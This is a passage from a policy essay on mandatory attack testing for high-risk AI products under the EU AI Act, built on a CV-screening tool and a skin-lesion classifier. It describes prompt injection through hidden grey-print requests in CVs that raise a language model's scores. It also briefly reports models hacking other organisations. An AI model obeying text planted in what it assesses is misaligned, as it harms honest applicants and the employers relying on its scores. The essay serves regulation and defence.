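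Withdrawal would then cause more deaths than it prevents unless attacks were very common. The words "as appropriate" in Article 20 allow the maker to reason this way when choosing between correction and withdrawal, but a maker that leaves a non-compliant device on the market must still make it compliant.

The CV tool has a lower threshold for switching off, because recruiters can go back to reading CVs themselves, though this takes longer. If employers use the tool through a browser, the seller can also disable the ranking within minutes and leave the rest running, whereas a device maker has to reach every clinic.

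### A replaced language model

Suppose the seller places the CV tool on the market in January 2028. In May, the language model's developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model in July and offers a successor. The following figures are invented.

The seller connects the successor to a test copy and first reruns 80 old attacks, none of which work. A contractor then spends ten working days searching for new attacks and finds that the successor responds more strongly to notes addressed to the assessor. A polite request in small grey print at the end of a CV now often raises the score. The contractor counts how often this attack works on 473 new CVs.

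| Test | Old model | New model | New model, changed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks that work, out of 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes with the strongest attack found, out of 473 CVs | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | Just under 1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Honest CVs that lose visible text, out of 300 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The weakness was new, so the regression set did not detect it. The seller keeps the old model in use for now and changes the scoring so that the new model only extracts facts and ordinary code calculates the score. The contractor must then search again, now for ways to make the model report false facts, before repeating the count on another 473 CVs. The changed tool passes, although three honest CVs lose text, the most the plan allows.

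All this takes about seven weeks, so 60 days' notice is just enough. With two weeks' notice, the seller would have had to disable the ranking or run a model that it hadn't tested properly. If it had noticed the replacement only after it happened, Article 20 would have required the seller to act as soon as the test failed. The seller would also have had to inform employers, who could then have re-ranked the applicants for vacancies that were still open.

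The seller does not need to report the trick under the Cyber Resilience Act if only the contractor has used it. If the new model had already been live in an installed version of the tool, and the logs showed that a real applicant had used the trick successfully, the seller might have had 24 hours to send an early warning.

The seller's first conformity assessment covered the replacement of the language model and listed the tests for it, so the new model alone is probably not a substantial modification. The new scoring method, a repair that the replacement made necessary, wasn't in that plan and changes how the tool judges every applicant, so it is more likely to require a new conformity assessment. Because hiring tools need only internal control, the seller can do this assessment itself before the old model becomes unavailable in July.

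## Whether attack testing should be a condition of sale

The seller in that example tested the new language model thoroughly, but nobody outside the company had to check its work. A less careful competitor could hide ten clumsy commands in ten CVs, see all ten fail and put its tool on sale the next day. Ten failures in a row are compatible with such commands succeeding up to 26% of the time.

The AI Act, on its most defensible reading, already requires providers to test against attacks that are a realistic risk for their product. Lawmakers could leave the rest to providers, or prescribe particular attacks, set a pass mark or require an outside tester. These choices would affect the two example products differently, mainly because a notified body already examines the lesion device, while nobody examines the CV tool.

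### Six possible rules

| Rule | Skin-lesion device | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| No specific duty | The notified body reviews whatever tests the maker's risk analysis led to | The seller decides which attacks matter and whether its tests were good enough |
| Duty to test and document, without a pass mark | Little change | The seller must have an attack-test report, even if it thinks attacks are unlikely |
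| Prescribed minimum set of attacks | For example pixel changes, pen marks and stickers | For example hidden text, pale print, praise and invented skills |
| Numerical threshold | For example fewer than 3% of melanomas missed because of a mark | For example fewer than 1% of planted commands successful |
| Testing by an outside body | The notified body or a laboratory runs the attacks itself | The first outside check of any kind |
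| Emphasis on testing after sale | Yearly attacks on devices from clinics | A full test after every change of language model, with results sent to the authority |

A duty to run attack tests and document the results would settle whether "testing" in Article 9 includes attacking. The seller of the CV tool could still sell it after reporting a terrible result. But an employer who read in the instructions that 30% of planted commands had worked would probably buy a different tool.

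A prescribed set of attacks would stop the seller from leaving out the obvious ones. But developers might defend against only those attacks and leave the product open to others. A list taken from the research literature would also make the maker of a skin-lesion model test tiny pixel changes even if nobody can alter its image files. The list would work better if it named the routes an attacker can use, such as hidden text or marks on the skin, and required testers to spend a minimum time looking for new attacks through each.

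A single numerical threshold for all high-risk systems would be hard to justify. At a limit of 0.1%, either company would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. The seller of the CV tool could generate 3,000 CVs by computer, but the maker of the lesion device would have to print and photograph 3,000 melanomas. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's approach to a safety-regulation principle that companies should reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. That point differs between products, so the principle supports separate limits for hiring tools and diagnostic devices, if lawmakers want limits at all.

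Outside testing would make the most difference for the CV tool. Testing after sale also suits this tool, because the seller can switch off its browser-based ranking within minutes. Testing after sale suits the lesion device less well, because a missed melanoma may be discovered only months later.

### What other regulators require

Three regimes already require companies to test their security. They were written mainly to address conventional hacking, but they show how regulators have dealt with the same choices.

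#### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer who wants to sell one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, a list of the software components, and information on how its processes provide reasonable assurance of security. The section took effect on 29 March 2023, but the FDA generally did not intend to turn applications away solely for missing this information before October 2023.

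The section itself does not mention attack tests. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product, but its recommendations do not bind manufacturers. It also recommends a report on who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they attacked, for how long, by what methods and with what results. If an outside company did the tests, the manufacturer should submit that company's original report. The manufacturer should also justify leaving any weakness unfixed and give a timetable for repairs it has postponed.

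The FDA's recommendations on testing set no pass mark, but they give the reviewer enough detail to recognise a weak test, such as two days' work by the developers' own colleagues. A company that makes AI software for assessing lesions and follows the recommendations could not simply write "tested against attacks" in its application.

The FDA's list of recommended tests includes malformed inputs but not adversarial examples. However, its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning, model inversion and model theft as threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* adds that the FDA treats cybersecurity as a core part of managing a device after sale, alongside monitoring its performance. In early 2026 the final version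 of the draft guidance was still on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda.

The FDA's draft also warns about rulers in clinical photographs of melanomas. If doctors photograph melanomas with a ruler and harmless moles without one, a classifier can learn to use the ruler as a sign of melanoma. This flaw is an accident of the training data, but anyone who knew about it could make the classifier miss a melanoma by leaving out the ruler.

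#### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes security testing an explicit condition of sale. Before a new type of car gets approval, the manufacturer must run "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its security measures. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this. The authority, or a technical service working for it, then does its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider.

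The manufacturer also needs a security management certificate, valid for at most three years, and must report to the authority at least once a year on its monitoring. The regulation combines a duty to test, a minimum list, an outside check and supervision after sale, but sets no numerical threshold.

#### Financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Under it, authorities select which firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. The testers use real attackers' methods on the firm's live systems, and the active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must use outside testers, while other firms can sometimes use their own staff.

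After the test, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority then attests that the firm followed the rules for the test, but does not certify that the firm is secure. DORA regulates companies that are already in business, so its tests are not a condition of sale.

| Regime | Before sale | Who tests | Pass mark | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B and the FDA's guidance | Manufacturer submits its test reports | Manufacturer or its contractor | None | Regular tests, for example every year |
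| UN Regulation 155 | No approval without sufficient tests | Manufacturer, then the authority on a sample | None | Yearly report |
| DORA | Not a condition of sale | Outside testers, or in some cases the firm's staff | None | At least every three years for selected firms |

#### Whether these rules changed anything

Regulation 155 has changed which cars are on sale. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, including models designed before the rule existed. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of the Macan in the EU that year because adapting the older design would have been too costly. The rule's effect on sales doesn't show that the remaining cars are harder to hack. The AI Act is less strict about older products, exempting most of them until their design changes significantly.

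It is unclear whether section 524B has made medical devices more secure. Commentary comes mainly from law firms and security vendors, and there seems to be no published comparison of devices approved before and after 2023. The FDA could produce one. It recommends that manufacturers record what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it took to reach the devices in use. Publishing yearly averages would at least show whether repairs have become faster.

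DORA is too recent to assess fairly. Firms can go up to three years between tests, so many may not complete their first one until 2028, and a second round is needed to see whether the same weaknesses return.

### Arguments for a duty

#### Buyers cannot see the weakness

Two CV tools can look identical in a sales demonstration even if one follows a third of hidden commands. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) compared the software market with the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell secure products from insecure ones won't pay extra for security, so sellers have little reason to provide it.

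Relying on contracts between sellers and employers would leave job applicants poorly protected. The United States has so far favoured voluntary guidance on AI risks, as Teichmann notes, and supporters of that approach can point out that a large employer could demand test results in its contract under any legal system. But an applicant who loses an interview to someone with a manipulated CV is not a party to that contract and will probably never find out what happened. The employer has a weaker interest in preventing this, because it loses only the difference in quality between two candidates.

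#### Harm may come before any correction

Teichmann reads the Act as combining precaution and proportionality. On this reading, a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. A provider can apply that rule only if it has measured the risk before sale. The argument for testing before sale is strongest for the lesion device, because a later software update does not help a patient whose melanoma the device has already missed.

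Device makers reply that delay also harms patients. MedTech Europe has long argued that overlapping rules slow down access to new devices. In an invented example, a device that detects 92% of melanomas replaces nurses who detect 80%, and it would photograph 1,000 melanomas a year. A three-month delay affects 250 of them, so

$$250 \times (0.92 - 0.80) = 30$$

more melanomas go undetected. The test makes up for this only if it prevents at least 30 misses later on, which is a lot if attacks are rare.

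The calculation assumes that testing delays the launch by three months. A maker that plans ahead can run most of its attacks during other assessments, and the FDA recommends testing early in development partly to avoid delaying release. The objection is therefore stronger against an outside test that can begin only when the product is finished, especially if testers have a waiting list.

#### Self-assessment rewards weak tests

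A seller that tests its own system badly saves money and gets a better test result. For this kind of reason, the EU's data protection authorities, in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, wanted outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry about self-regulation, arguing that providers' discretion and industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the Act's requirements for AI agents. Research gives some support to this concern. Croce and Hein found that almost every model they re-tested was less robust than its developers had claimed, even though many of those developers were academics with nothing to sell.

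In 2021 the Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, so internal checks with strong enforcement after sale were more realistic than outside assessment for most Annex III systems. Lawmakers accepted this, but wrote in a recital that they were limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission's argument becomes weaker as the number of competent testers grows.

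Outside testers may be no stricter than in-house ones if the provider chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

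The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than resistance to attack. The experiment is still the best reason to be sceptical of a rule that requires only "an independent test". If lawmakers want outside testing of hiring tools, an authority should assign the tester and repeat a sample of the tests.

### Arguments against a duty

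#### There are no agreed measures

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, criticises the Act's cybersecurity requirements as too vague to support a trustworthy certificate. She overstates her case when she says that Article 15 deals only with model training, because paragraph 5 of the final text also covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which target finished models. Her broader complaint about vagueness is more convincing. Tamponi and colleagues also found the planned robustness standards too general, and Teichmann points out that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms to fundamental rights and leaves the details to standards bodies and regulators.

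American and UN regulators have in effect accepted that a test can be compulsory without an agreed numerical limit. The FDA's reviewers and the vehicle authorities judge each company's tests against the risks of its product. CEN and CENELEC seem to be taking the same approach in their draft standard, which includes a clause on acceptance criteria but leaves little room for fixed limits.

Requiring a test without setting a pass mark works for the lesion device, because a notified body can judge the results. It works less well for the CV tool, because the seller would be left to judge its own results. The lack of agreed measures is therefore a good argument against a numerical pass mark, but not against requiring a documented test.

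#### Results age

A certificate issued in November may be a poor guide to the product in May. Casarosa notes that a cybersecurity standard can also become outdated quickly, and that the Act sets no timetable for revising the common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if harmonised standards are missing. Gardhouse and colleagues object to occasional checks on AI agents for a similar reason.

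Some officials now stress monitoring after sale. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials called for developers to have tools that monitor their systems for security risks. They were responding to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked other organisations. Those incidents were attacks by models, not on them, so they are little help in deciding how often to re-test a skin-lesion classifier.

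The rules for cars and medical devices deal with ageing by adding later checks to the first test. The FDA suggests an interval matched to the risk, such as a year. An early test also makes later ones more informative. In the earlier example, planted commands succeeded in 14 of 473 CVs with the successor model. The seller could see how much worse that model was because it had counted one success with the old model. Without a test before sale, the seller has no earlier result to compare with the first test after sale.

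#### Small firms would pay most

In November 2023 DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, and a group of national associations warned that bringing a single AI product to market under the Act could cost a company with 50 employees more than €300,000. This figure covers far more than attack tests. It is similar to the €193,000 to €330,000 that a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated for building a quality management system from scratch. The seller of the CV tool needs such a system under Article 17 whether or not it has to test its product against attacks.

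The same study estimated that meeting the requirement for robustness and accuracy would cost about €10,700 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or roughly 6%. The estimate is five years old, predates hiring tools built on large language models and does not separate attack tests from other work. Hiring a specialist contractor to search carefully for new attacks could cost more. Even so, requiring attack tests would probably add a cost much closer to €10,700 than to €300,000.

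Lawmakers have usually answered the cost argument with exemptions. DORA, for example, exempts the smallest firms from threat-led tests. Company size is a poor guide for AI products, because a start-up with five employees can sell a tool that ranks a million applicants. It would make more sense to link the depth of the test to the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. Teichmann similarly proposes scaling the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. Small companies could then get help with the cost. The Act already usually gives them free access to regulatory sandboxes, and a public collection of invented CVs with planted commands would save each seller from writing its own.

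#### A passed test may create false confidence

Casarosa fears that certificates based on weak standards will never earn the trust of the people who use or deploy AI systems. Those people could also trust the certificates too much. Suppose 2% of planted commands fool the CV tool, but recruiters notice something odd in half of those cases, so 1% of the commands produce an undeserved interview. A new test then leads the seller to reduce the share that fool the tool to 1%. If recruiters see the certificate and stop looking, 1% of planted commands will still produce an undeserved interview.

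Financial supervisors have a partial answer in DORA's attestation, which confirms how a firm tested but not that it is secure. The seller could do the same in its instructions. "One of 473 planted commands succeeded in November 2027, after a ten-day search for the strongest attack" is more useful to an employer than "protected against prompt injection". Busy recruiters may not read either sentence, so the instructions should also tell them to keep reading the CVs of top-ranked applicants.

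#### Providers cannot inspect the models they rent

Momcilovic and colleagues point out that companies building on another developer's language model usually have limited access to it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a wider "many hands" problem, in which several companies develop and run an AI agent and disclosure duties do not settle who is responsible for a failure. A seller could reasonably object that a compulsory test makes it responsible for a model it cannot fully inspect.

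The FDA has dealt with a similar complaint about third-party software. It expects manufacturers to assess the security of every component, including those from other companies, but accepts that they may not control the source code. In that case, they should explain how they would update or replace the component if support ended. One option is for the supplier to deposit the code with a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow. The seller of the CV tool could seek a similar arrangement for the language model, so that an old version stays available while the contractor tests its successor.

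DORA also lets several financial firms take part in one pooled test of a shared technology supplier when testing could disrupt the supplier's other customers. The supplier arranges the test with an outside tester. Ten sellers of hiring tools that use the same language model could do the same. A specialist would run white-box attacks on the developer's premises, using typical CVs and scoring instructions, and each seller would test its own PDF reader and filters. Sellers' lack of access to the model's parameters is therefore a reason to share some of the work, but it does not excuse them from attacking their finished tools, which requires no such access.

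### Whether there are enough testers

If nobody could complete attack testing on time, making it a condition of sale would keep safe products off the market along with unsafe ones. In 2023 the European Parliament and Council extended the deadlines for moving older devices to the new Medical Device Regulation, partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify them all in time. The lesion device also depends on notified bodies, and the new codes that describe their expertise include none for attack testing.

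Compulsory outside tests for hiring tools would add to the demand for specialists. Suppose one test takes a specialist 30 working days, including the search, the count and the report. A specialist who works 200 days a year can complete six or seven tests. Every 1,000 products would then need about 150 full-time specialists, before any retests. Experience also seems scarce, since many respondents to the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues were new to auditing robustness.

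Authorities could get much of the benefit by testing a random sample. Suppose they test 5% of hiring tools each year and impose the maximum fine on every seller whose tests turn out to be worthless. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, that maximum is €300,000, so the expected fine is

$$0.05 \times 300{,}000 = €15{,}000$$

a year. This is more than the €10,700 that Renda and colleagues estimated for robustness and accuracy, so even a seller that cared only about money would have a reason to test properly. In practice authorities rarely impose the maximum, and they would need to test more tools to have the same effect. But 50 tests a year for every 1,000 products would need only about eight specialists.

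### The EU's planned evaluation capacity

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) promises new European testing expertise, but for a different purpose. The Commission wants to set up an EU evaluation capacity for AI models in 2027, noting that most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. It also plans to propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

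The new evaluators will examine the most advanced general-purpose models for systemic risks. They will assess, for instance, whether a model could help hackers and whether its developer's safeguards work. A footnote in the EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI states that the evaluation capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, so it will not approve the lesion device or the CV tool. It might evaluate the language model inside the CV tool, but for systemic risks and without the seller's PDF reader or scoring instructions. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the plan, mentions evaluating AI models "before they are placed on the EU market", which could be misread as including the models in ordinary products.

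The plan also includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, for organisations that want to try out AI as a tool for defending their own networks. A hospital could use it to find out how well a model detects intruders. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will run the platform, and participants will bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. It sounds closer to what the two companies need, but the European Commission does not intend it for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act.

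The plan refers companies to the existing provisions of the AI Act on poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and adds no new duty to test. It mentions funding for research on defences, including three projects that start at the end of 2026 and cover adversarial attacks among other threats. The evaluators' methods and criteria could later be useful to notified bodies. In the short term, however, the new evaluation capacity may compete with notified bodies for staff, since it is due in 2027 and by August 2028 they need people who can judge attack tests.
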